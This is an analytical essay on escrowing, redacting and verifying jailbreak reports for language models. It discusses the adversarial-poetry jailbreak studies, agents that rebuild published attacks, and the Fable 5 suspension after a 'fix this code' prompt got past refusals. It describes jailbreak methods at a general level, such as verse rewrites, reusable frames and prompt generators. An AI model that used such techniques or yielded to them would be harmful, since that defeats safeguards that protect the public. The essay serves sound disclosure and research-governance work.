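No jailbreak escrow seems to have opened between August and mid-November 2026. The main development is the Forum's rating framework, which could give holders a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware points out that the framework's baseline moves as models improve, so a holder that uses it should state the version and the date of its rating.

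An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to the creation of Gold Eagle, a new US government clearinghouse. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes its task as coordinating the repair of software vulnerabilities that AI discovers, and Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reports that it has already started taking in and ranking them. A flaw that a jailbroken model finds in a web server belongs there, but the prompt used to jailbreak the model apparently doesn't.

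### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a new independent organisation to handle jailbreaks from first report to publication. It would accept reports year-round from anyone who passes an identity check and signs the narrower kind of non-disclosure agreement they recommend. It would grade each jailbreak against a single rubric, written with input from all the frontier developers, and ask outside specialists to validate the answers that appear to meet it.

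The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that leaves reasonable time for a fix. It would also help developers share remedies, for example by hosting data for training filters. When the embargo ended, it would help the tester publish under her own name and would pay her a bounty funded by the developers. It would publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

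The statistics might be the most valuable part. Outsiders can't currently tell whether a developer that ignored one report ignores most of them, but a public record of reports and repair times would show them. The simultaneous warning would also spare testers from contacting companies one by one, which Zhu and colleagues estimate can take a day or more of filling in forms if a flaw affects a dozen organisations.

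Barton-Cooper and Gleave designed the clearinghouse mainly to get jailbreaks fixed, and it would need additions to settle public disputes. They don't propose that it publish a verdict when a claim fails its check, give sceptics access to the prompts or set a date for releasing them. A reader would know that the clearinghouse had graded a jailbreak as severe but would have to trust the grade. To check its grading, a second group of experts could regrade a random sample of its cases every year, including cases it had rejected.

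Longpre and Appel (2025) also called for similar shared reporting and coordination infrastructure in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They drew on a paper with 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard FLARE-AI as a first step towards their clearinghouse, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

### How biologists did it

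Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences, such as those that encode toxins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., *Science*, October 2025) reported that AI could redesign such proteins so that the software failed to recognise them. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the researchers sent their sequences to four developers of screening software, whose programs failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous ones. After the developers patched the programs, each missed only a few percent.

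These sequences raise almost the same problem as jailbreak prompts. Other scientists need them to check the result and test their own screening, but a criminal could use them to order a toxin from a company that hadn't installed the patch. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the researchers and the journal withheld some of the information and asked a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to decide who has a legitimate reason to see it.

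Microsoft researchers led the work, and the company's *When AI Meets Biology* explains the terms. The material is divided into tiers, with critical software in a higher tier than technical data, and approved users sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can declassify material when the risks subside. If it can no longer run the scheme, another trusted organisation is to take over. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the scheme in perpetuity.

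A jailbreak escrow could copy much of this, including the tiers. Any researcher with a confirmed identity might get a prompt for phishing emails, while a few vetted chemists could read a prompt for nerve agents on the holder's premises. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses a proposal to apply the same principle to biological AI tools, with stricter access for riskier ones.

The IBBIS scheme, however, has no fixed end date. Material can stay restricted for as long as IBBIS thinks the risk persists, and nobody has to explain why it is still secret. That is defensible for toxins, but a holder that did the same with every jailbreak could keep findings secret indefinitely. Anthropic's deadlines for ordinary software flaws make publication the default. An escrow holder could give every deposit a review date, perhaps a year away, on which it must either release the prompt or publish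 its reason for waiting.

A jailbreak escrow would also have to run its test promptly, because a hosted model will probably be gone in five years. IBBIS doesn't have this problem, since the protein sequences will be just as useful to an approved scientist then.

### Offering the prompts on request

Many researchers offer to share the material themselves instead of using a third party. *ADVERSA*, for example, which recorded jailbreaks in 4 of 15 conversations with three commercial models, offers the full prompts to researchers who ask, but offers summaries of the two withheld requests only to "verified AI safety researchers".

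This requires almost no resources and can start on the day of publication. It may be enough for *ADVERSA*, whose jailbreaks use well-known strategies, which is why the author didn't notify any developers. But the paper doesn't explain how a researcher gets verified, how long the offer lasts or where someone can appeal a refusal. The author, an independent researcher, decides all of this alone.

Authors who handle requests for their own prompts choose who may check their work. They can send the prompts to friendly colleagues and ignore a critic, who can't tell whether the author is refusing or no longer reads that email address. Even an honest author may change jobs, lose the files or grow tired of answering. A public list of requests, with the date and outcome of each, would expose the worst abuses. An author could also leave a copy of the prompts with a researcher at another university who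 has agreed to handle requests.

### Leaks

An escrow holder might have hundreds of working jailbreaks, while a tester's laptop might contain only one, so the escrow holder is a much better target. Longpre and colleagues warn that any central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and FLARE-AI avoids the problem by not storing reports. An escrow holder can't avoid it completely, but it can keep the store small. It could delete dangerous answers after the experts have graded them, keeping only the hashes and scores, and release prompts once they are harmless.

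Staff and visiting experts could also leak a prompt. If each person who sees it has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 people and 3% with three. So the holder should show each prompt to as few people as possible. Nobody needs to read it between the check and the release, so the holder can encrypt the file for that period and split the key between two other organisations. A thief would then have to break into all three.

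### Funders and governments

Whoever pays the holder may try to influence it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sponsors CERT/CC's notes, and the developers would pay the bounties in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse. An endowment like the one for IBBIS gives some protection, because donors can't threaten to cut money they have already given. Developers could also pay a fixed levy, set before anyone knows whose model will do badly.

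The experts may have their own ties to developers or governments. Gleave's FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI and the EU's AI Office, among others. It would be well qualified to grade jailbreaks, but a reader would want to know whether it had a contract with the developer whose model was jailbroken. Few people have the skill to grade jailbreaks, and developers or governments have probably employed many of them. Banning all such ties could leave nobody to do the grading, so it makes more sense to disclose the ties and pick graders who don't work for the company concerned.

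A government might want to keep a jailbreak for its own use. The US National Security Agency built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept the flaw secret. The tool leaked in 2017, and the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the order behind Gold Eagle gives the same agency a part in the clearinghouse. A tester worried about this could insist on a non-government holder, or lodge copies in two countries so that neither government can suppress the finding.

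### Liability

To check prompts, the holder's staff would have to do what developers' usage policies forbid, on many companies' models. HackerOne has written a standard safe harbour for AI testing. Companies that adopt it grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service and support them if third parties bring claims over authorised work. But Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) notes that the safe harbour covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls. A holder that checks a prompt on five developers' models would need all five to adopt it.

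A developer's promise can't make illegal material legal. Longpre and colleagues point out that possessing sexual images of children may be a crime even if an AI made them and the holder wants them only as evidence. FLARE-AI therefore directs people with such reports to the authorities and doesn't accept the material. An escrow holder would have to do the same, so it couldn't verify jailbreaks that produce these images, which are among the most serious. It might also be sued if a leaked prompt contributed to an attack, and a small non-profit would want insurance or government protection before accepting prompts that elicit help with weapons.

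### Unequal access

Vetting favours people with a university address and a well-known supervisor. An independent researcher, or one from a country with poor relations with the holder's government, may never be approved. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the organisations they consulted for FLARE-AI were mainly North American and European. A holder that used the same network to find its reviewers would have the same bias.

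Sceptics can sometimes test a jailbreak without seeing the prompt. The holder could let anyone choose a test question from a public list of fairly safe ones, run it with the secret prompt, and send back the answer after checking that it doesn't reveal the prompt. Even someone with no credentials could then check whether a supposedly universal jailbreak works on a question they chose. The holder would need to limit the number of questions, because an attacker could otherwise use the service itself as a jailbreak.

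### When the model changes before the check

If the developer blocks the prompt before the holder reruns it, the holder can no longer check whether it worked and can confirm only the date the tester deposited it.

The remedy is to rerun the prompts before reporting the jailbreak and grade the answers later. The tester deposits her prompts, the holder reruns them within a day and saves the answers, and she then reports to the developers. This delays the report by a day at most, and the experts can take weeks to grade the saved answers. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, she should report it at once and let the holder rerun what it can.

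A holder that receives the prompts too late to test them on the old version can ask the developer to reopen it for an afternoon. Government institutes are the most likely to get this access. If the developer refuses, the holder should record the refusal and the date of its request in its statement.

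## Publishing a redacted report

A tester who has reported her jailbreak, and perhaps found a third party to hold the prompts, still has to decide what to publish. A redacted report leaves out the parts she judges dangerous. Every cut makes her claim harder to check, some far more than others.

The best-known recent case is Icaro Lab's study of poems, published in November 2025 and revised in January 2026. Icaro Lab is a group in Rome that brings together the company DEXAI and researchers from Sapienza University.

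### A jailbreak study without the jailbreaks

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in prose will answer it when it is written as a poem. They wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, containing requests about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI systems escaping control. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. The rate for individual models ranged from 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 100% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

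Twenty poems could be an unrepresentative sample, so the team also had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 harmful prompts from an MLCommons benchmark into verse under one fixed instruction. The benchmark prompts got unsafe answers 8.08% of the time in prose and 43.07% of the time in verse. The effect varied widely by developer. The rate rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. One Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers in verse than in prose.

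Bisconti and colleagues withheld both the handwritten and the converted poems, and truncated their examples of unsafe answers. They printed a harmless poem about a baker in place of a real prompt. It ends by asking how to make a layered cake, and shows readers roughly what a request in verse looks like. But safeguards aren't meant to block cake recipes, so readers can't test them by running the poem.

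### The argument over the poems

The researchers told WIRED that the verse was too dangerous to share, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. They said they were being careful because the method was "probably easier than one might think". Landymore, in *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, quotes one of them, Matteo Prandi, as saying that the poems were something "almost everybody can do".

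That is an odd reason for secrecy, because if almost everybody can write such a poem, 20 more add little to what attackers can already do. Federico Pierucci, another of the researchers, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that no specialist had written the prompts and that the team may have been "terrible poets". A better reason to withhold the handwritten poems is that five of them served as examples for the model that converted the benchmark, so someone who had those five could use them to produce many more.

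Bruce Schneier, a security expert, disagreed with the decision to withhold the poems and wrote in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* that the team should release its data. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, objected more specifically that language models had written most of the poems and also judged the answers, which risks circularity. Withholding the poems made this harder to audit. All three judges were among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had also converted the prompts.

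None of this shows that the results are wrong. But seven of the ten researchers list DEXAI as an affiliation, and a reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that the company has a commercial interest in AI safety problems. Outsiders would normally address this concern by checking the data.

The lab could have published the 100 defamation poems with the models' answers, after removing anything about real people, and withheld the weapon poems. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of harm, including defamation, breaches of intellectual property and weapons, and the converted prompts worked about as well on defamation (48%) as on weapons (45%). A published poem about defamation might still teach someone how to write one about weapons, but by Prandi's own account, that person would hardly need the example.

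### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can rerun only the prose half of the study. The benchmark prompts are openly licensed, and the paper names the models. Several are open-weight, so anyone with the hardware can send them the same 1,200 prompts and check whether about 8% get unsafe answers.

Readers can also check the arithmetic. The 25 success rates for the handwritten poems average 62%, and so do the separate rates for the 20 poems. The text and tables disagree in places. According to the text, Claude models gave unsafe answers to 45–55% of the poems, but the table lists 10%, 35% and 45%. The text lists eight poems about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and three about loss of control, while the table lists seven and four. The second discrepancy is trivial, but nobody outside the lab can settle it, because that requires reading the poems.

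A sceptic could test the main finding, that verse weakens safeguards, by writing new poems, or having a model write them, and comparing the results with those from prose prompts. They couldn't reproduce the 43% figure exactly, because the instruction for converting prompts into verse included five of the withheld poems.

In May 2026 the lab made replication easier by publishing *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), which includes a conversion prompt, a sample poem about a cyberattack, and the tested model's answers to several versions of the poem. That model, the open-weight Qwen3-14B, gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of the prose prompts and 46.92% of the poems. People checked all the labels this time. The result agrees well with the earlier one, but the lab used the same rewriting model and the same three judges, so any error in that set-up would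 probably affect both studies. A replication by an independent team with its own judge would add much stronger evidence.

Readers had to take the 62% on trust, and the missing material matters in several ways.

One table's caption calls the poems the "Top 20", which suggests that the researchers picked them from a larger set. Elsewhere they describe only a set of 20. If they wrote 60 poems and kept the best 20, the 62% success rate applies only to the best third. The lab's next study, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), has a similar problem. It reports a 71.3% success rate for 40 short stories across 26 models, but the caption of a table with the same overall figure attributes it to the ten best prompts.

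The rules for judging the poems counted an answer as unsafe if it merely engaged with a harmful request in a compliant way, so an answer could count as unsafe without containing harmful information. The two examples of unsafe answers break off before they reach any instructions. The Scots Gaelic bomb recipe looked convincing for about that length too, but turned out to have no useful content. The printed rules for the later study of stories improve on this by no longer including mere compliance, but readers can't tell how far the change would lower the 62% reported for the poems.

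Bisconti and colleagues report "strong" agreement between people and the models that judged the answers, but give no figure for it. They say in one place that people rated 5% of all answers and in another that people rated 600, which is about 1%. They also acknowledge that language models tend to label too many answers unsafe, yet argue that their own rates are probably a lower bound because they judged conservatively. Either could be true, and someone with a few hundred of the answers could find out which in a day or two.

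Some of the more detailed claims rest on very few answers. The researchers suggest that smaller models resist poems better, citing GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, where the poems worked 0%, 5% and 10% of the time, or on zero, one and two poems out of 20. If poems like these worked on a model 14% of the time, it would still resist 20 in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.86^20 ≈ 0.05. The converted prompts support the same order much better, with rates of 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1% over 1,200 prompts. Readers can make this comparison only because the lab published the number of prompts and a separate rate for each model, neither of which would help an attacker.

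### Forms of redaction

A harmless stand-in can remove nearly all the danger, as the baker poem does, but it leaves readers nothing to test. Its safety depends on which part of the prompt makes the jailbreak succeed. In a poem, the request and the wording are hard to separate, so a poem about cake reveals little about how to attack a model. Other jailbreaks put a reusable frame around an arbitrary request, and a tester who prints that frame with a harmless request inside has published the jailbreak. The study of stories comes close to this. It withholds the real prompts and answers, and the lab decides case by case who may see them, but its censored example removes only the harmful content and keeps the structure of the attack.

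A tester can describe her method and leave out the wording of her prompts, as the lab did at first. Readers can then try to replicate the findings with prompts of their own, but they can't rerun the original test.

She can also publish the program or instruction that generates the prompts and withhold the prompts it produced. Outsiders can then generate a new batch and see whether they get a similar success rate. In some ways this is a better test than rerunning the original prompts, because it shows whether the first batch was typical. But withholding only the prompts gives weak protection, because a generator that turns any harmful request into a working prompt is more useful to an attacker than a list of old prompts.

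Publishing the prompts without the models' answers keeps dangerous instructions out of the report, but anyone can run prompts that still work, so this approach makes sense once the developer has blocked them. Readers can't rescore the original answers, which is a serious loss if the model is no longer available. Publishing the scores partly makes up for this. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) comes with code and processed results, so readers can rebuild its tables, but it omits outside services' outputs that can't be redistributed. Its data statement describes the package as meant for evaluation and reproduction "rather than a turnkey attack tool". This description warrants some caution, because code that lets a reviewer reproduce an attack will generally let anyone else do so too.

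Some testers could publish full transcripts for open-weight models only, so that anyone can rerun the test on the same downloaded file. The results are weak evidence about hosted models, even those from the same developer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe answers to 50% of the handwritten poems, while its hosted GPT-5 did so for 10%. A tester should still try her prompts on hosted models before publishing them, because the same 20 poems worked on both kinds of model.

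Finally, a tester can publish everything after a fix. If the fix comes quickly, this option restricts checking the least, but a broad weakness may never be fixed. Pierucci told DW that one could in principle rewrite a harmful request in countless ways that might not trigger the safeguards. A developer can quickly block 20 poems without doing much to stop other harmful requests in verse, so the tester should also set a review date.

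| What the tester publishes | Danger removed | Checking lost |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless stand-in | Nearly all, unless it contains a reusable frame | Any test of whether the jailbreak works |
| The method without exact wording | Much for complex attacks, little for simple ones | Reruns; replication remains possible |
| The generator without the generated prompts | Little | Whether the original batch was typical |
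| The prompts without the answers | Little until a fix, then most of it | Rescoring the original answers |
| Full transcripts for open-weight models only | Most of the danger to hosted models, if the prompts don't work on them | All claims about hosted models |
| Everything, after a fix | Most of it, if the fix covers close variants | Reruns on hosted versions that have gone offline |

### How much a written method gives away

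Fang and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether omitting details from a report stops people from reproducing a jailbreak. Their AI agents rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks in an average of 28.2 minutes each and usually came within a few percentage points of the published success rate.

For eight of the attacks, the agents had only the paper and no usable code. Fang and colleagues don't give a separate average for these, but based on the rates in their table, the eight fell short of the published rates by 4.5 points on average, while the 22 with code came out about two points above. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 5.2 points for the eight and 5.7 for all 30, so the agents came about as close without code as with it.

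Withholding the code may therefore not make a paper safe, but readers can still check some papers without it. The agents rebuilt five attacks both with and without the code. Working from the text alone, they got a success rate of 54.3% for one attack, compared with 48.0% in the original paper, so a sceptic could have confirmed that claim without the code.

The value of the code varied widely among the five. It raised the success rate of one simple attack by 5.3 points and that of the most elaborate by 48.6. Withholding code therefore offers some protection when an attack depends on many small choices that the paper leaves out. It also makes a failed replication of such an attack weaker evidence against the original claim.

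The study covers a favourable sample. All 30 attacks had been good enough to publish, and Fang and colleagues took only papers with results on one of two well-known benchmarks. They tried to match one result per paper, and in 29 of the 30 cases the target was from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The extra repairs for attacks that fell far short of the published result also raised the average, since nobody made a similar correction to those that exceeded it.

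A faithful copy of an old attack does not always work against a newer model. When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on the same questions with the same judge, the average success rate was 74.5% against GPT-4o, but 29.5% against the newer GPT-5.1 and 9.1% against gpt-oss-120b. One of the attacks still reached 94% against GPT-5.1.

The first poetry paper was harder to rebuild than most of these because the lab had printed no prompt templates. No study has measured how closely outsiders can match a published success rate when researchers have deliberately removed the wording. Somebody could measure this with few resources by removing the templates from 30 papers that contain them, having the agents rebuild the attacks, and comparing the success rates with those from the full text.

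### The dispute over the bird flu papers

Biologists had a bitter argument about redaction in 2011 and 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

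Scientists who monitored the virus in birds had good reason to see those details, since they could look for the same mutations in the wild. The plan was to give the full text to people with a legitimate need for it, but nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified or for sending it across borders. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March, the advisory board considered revised versions and changed its mind, supporting publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

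The board had asked for redaction before anyone had set up a way for legitimate readers to get the redacted details. The 2025 scheme for AI-designed proteins avoided this problem because an organisation was ready to handle requests when the paper came out. A jailbreak tester who writes "prompts available to qualified researchers" should also know who will decide which researchers qualify, or she may have to choose between publishing in full and not publishing at all.

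The comparison is limited because flu researchers were arguing about a virus that could have started a pandemic, and no one could have protected the world's population the way a developer can patch a model. The details of the flu research were also useful for surveillance over many years. The exact wording of a jailbreak loses most of its practical use once the model is gone, and is then mainly useful for checking the reported findings.

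### What security conferences expect

Conferences can make researchers justify their redactions. The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading conference in the field, expects authors by default to share their artifacts, meaning the code, data and other material behind the results. Authors who can't share something have to explain why in the paper. The 2026 symposium also asks for a discussion of ethics. Volunteers can then test accepted papers' artifacts and award badges to the artifacts that work.

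Under the disclosure guidance of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading conference, 45 to 90 days' notice to affected vendors is normally enough, and authors should delay publication longer only in exceptional cases. That period suits a jailbreak paper reasonably well, although the developer may not have a fix by then.

A rule that allows exceptions lets authors withhold a dangerous prompt but requires them to say that they did, whereas nearly half of the papers in Happe and Cito's survey never mentioned release. A conference could also let its volunteers rerun withheld prompts in confidence, so that a paper could carry a badge for results that readers can't reproduce. The volunteers would need to do this before the model changed, which could be difficult because conference reviews take months.

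These rules don't apply to preprints, which researchers can post without peer review. The poetry study first appeared as a preprint, and newspapers reported its success rates within days or weeks. A tester who posts her own report has to apply the conference's standard herself.

### A sample redacted entry

The following entry is invented. In it, Marlowe 2.3 is a reading assistant that discusses crime novels but refuses to reveal the murderer. A tester has found a prompt that makes it name the murderer, and she publishes this entry on 15 May, before the developer has a fix.

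| Part of the record | Entry | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One prompt gets Marlowe 2.3 to name the murderer in most of the novels tested | Public |
| Set-up | Web app, ordinary account, 4 May; system prompt and temperature unknown | Public |
| Requests | "Who is the murderer?" for 40 listed novels, ten tries each | Public |
| Result | Correct name in 312 of 400 tries (78%); 6 of 400 (1.5%) without the prompt | Public, with the score for every try |
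| Judge | A script that looks for the murderer's name; the tester read 100 random answers and disagreed with it on three | Public, including the script |
| Method | A fixed instruction before the question, with no follow-up messages | Public |
| Exact prompt | 212 words | Checkers only, until the release date |
| Earlier attempts | 22 other wordings, none of which worked in more than 2 of 40 tries | Number and scores public; wording for checkers |
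| Answers | All 800, in full | Public for five novels with famous endings; the rest for checkers |
| Spare variants | Ten more wordings that work, for testing the fix | Held back from everyone |
| Commitment | Hashes of the prompt, answers and spare variants, posted on 4 May | Hashes public; checkers get the salts for files they may see |
| Independent rerun | A librarian with no ties to the developer ran the prompt from her own account on 5 May; it worked in 74 of 100 tries | Public, with her name |
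| Developer's response | Told on 6 May; reproduced the result on 11 May; promises a filter by 1 June | Public |
| Access for checkers | A university library decides within 14 days and publishes the number of refusals | Public |
| Release date | Prompt and answers on 1 September, or a published reason for waiting | Public |

A reader who never sees the prompt can still check a fair amount using the entry. He can ask Marlowe the 40 questions without the prompt and see whether the assistant nearly always refuses. He can run the script on the published answers, look for mistakes, and write to the librarian. If he suspects that the tester picked her best wording, he can see in the entry that she tried 22 others.

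The spare variants are the only material that no checker can see. Once the tester has tried them against the new filter, she can add the results to the entry and move the variants to the checkers' file.

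## Judging a claim when the prompts are withheld

Most people who have to judge a jailbreak claim will never see the prompt. A journalist may have only a screenshot and a company's denial, and an official only a colleague's summary of a phone call. In June 2026 the US government cut off all users' access to a popular AI model because of a jailbreak report the public couldn't read. The argument that followed is a good test of what outsiders can conclude from secondhand evidence.

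### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected partners for defensive work because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, meant to make it safe for general use.

On Thursday evening Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past some of those safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat",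 and was given no further details.

The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

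Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That general risk is a reason to control any powerful model, but it doesn't explain what the jailbreak did.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional filter. Neither Amazon, Anthropic nor the government appears to have published the report since.

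### Who saw the report and what they concluded

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Anthropic privately sent her the report for her opinion, and that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

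By Moussouris's account, Amazon's researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote some new code with deliberate ones. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the answers into scripts that tested the repairs. She concluded that this was not a bypass, because defenders need AI models to do this kind of work.

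Anthropic also considered the finding minor, because weaker models had matched it, but didn't go as far as she did. On 30 June it acknowledged that Amazon had found a way past the safeguards, and called it a borderline case. Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, and said the technique had unblocked only one of these.

The two accounts differ on one important detail. Anthropic says the model once produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw, whereas Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing patches. Both may be describing the same code, since a script that tests a patch often has to trigger the flaw, and could then show how to attack an unpatched copy. Readers would need to see the code to know whether this is the case.

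Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic says its new filter stops the technique almost every time but also blocks more harmless requests, which is roughly the drawback she predicted.

Part of the government's view became public on 13 June, when David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. But Sacks said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is secondhand too.

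In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, answered questions at a congressional hearing. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". He wouldn't confirm or deny whether Amazon played a part in it. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, a testing institute elsewhere in the department.

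Anthropic also cites CAISI, saying that its researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't seem to have published its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever considered the June jailbreak dangerous. Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. His approval doesn't show whether the jailbreak was serious, because the government would have approved the repaired model either way.

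Amazon has not described the finding. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon's reason for testing the model is also unclear. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a WIRED journalist who heard that Amazon tests the model regularly because it runs on Amazon's systems.

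More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and the number soon grew to about 100. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports their argument that models like Mythos are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", since other models were already doing similar work. The signatories' expertise makes the letter good evidence about what other models can do. But Moussouris was apparently the only signatory who had read Amazon's report, so the letter provides almost no evidence about what Amazon found. A journalist who wrote that 100 experts had dismissed the jailbreak would be treating one expert's review as 100 separate reviews.

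### An argument about severity

Anthropic never denied that Fable 5 had answered Amazon's prompts. An independent rerun would probably have confirmed that the prompts worked, and the two sides would still have disagreed about whether this was dangerous.

Anthropic compared the results with what weaker models could do. That is the right way to judge how much the reported answers would help an attacker, and its draft severity scale later used the same comparison. But it doesn't rule out the technique unlocking something worse. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted. If those flaws were easy to find, weak and strong models would both find them, and the results wouldn't show how much more a strong model could do.

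thezvi describes the government's best argument with an image of a bear that leaves its cage and eats two flowers. The bear has harmed nobody, but the cage is open. He doesn't think this applies to Fable 5, and proposes an experiment that could prove him wrong:

1. Take valuable, unpatched code in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that two weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, couldn't exploit.
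2. Ask people who don't know where the flaw is to attack the code using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique.
3. Have others try with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and compare the results.

If the people using Fable 5 did clearly better, the technique would have unlocked some of what makes Mythos dangerous. If they did no better over many such flaws, Anthropic's view would be much more convincing. The organisers would need to keep the experiment secret because it uses live flaws, but they could publish the scores. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and outsiders can't run it on the version Amazon tested because Anthropic has since changed the filters.

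Some of the withheld evidence was probably safe to release. If Moussouris's description is right, part of the test code contained flaws that anyone could look up. Amazon could have named those flaws and published Fable 5's repairs for the ones with existing patches, while withholding the exploit code. Anyone could then have given GPT-5.5 the same code and checked Anthropic's comparison. Keeping this material secret protected very little once Moussouris had published the three-word prompt.

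Anthropic's choice of Moussouris to read the report caused a separate problem, though she is highly qualified and was open about who had invited her. There is good reason to believe her description of the experiment, because Amazon and the government both had the report and could have corrected her. Her judgment that the finding was harmless deserves less weight, because Anthropic chose her and she had spent years arguing for exemptions from export controls for defensive security work. She also describes reading the report but doesn't mention running the prompts.

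Her review didn't persuade the administration. Kahn cites an Axios story in which an unnamed source said officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice had inflamed the dispute. Her politics have no bearing on what the report contained. Still, Anthropic could have made the objection harder to raise by asking the government to name a second reader. If both readers had described the experiment the same way, the public could have trusted the description and focused on the argument about severity.

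### The government's reasons for secrecy

Officials had a legitimate reason to say little on 12 June. They believed that a working jailbreak gave access to a dangerous model, and Anthropic hadn't fixed it. Describing the method could have helped attackers during the hours the model was still online. The department sends this type of letter privately to individual companies, so the omission of the method doesn't suggest a cover-up.

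The government may also have known more than Amazon told it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, mentions reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. Anthropic's understanding was that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If there were others, Moussouris's review doesn't cover them.

Protecting intelligence sources could be another reason to withhold evidence. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos, and officials could hardly publish the basis for that suspicion. But Anthropic says officials never raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak, and thezvi cites reporting by The Verge that the suspicion came from confusion with an incident weeks earlier. Secret evidence may exist, but a reader can't count that possibility as support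 for the claim.

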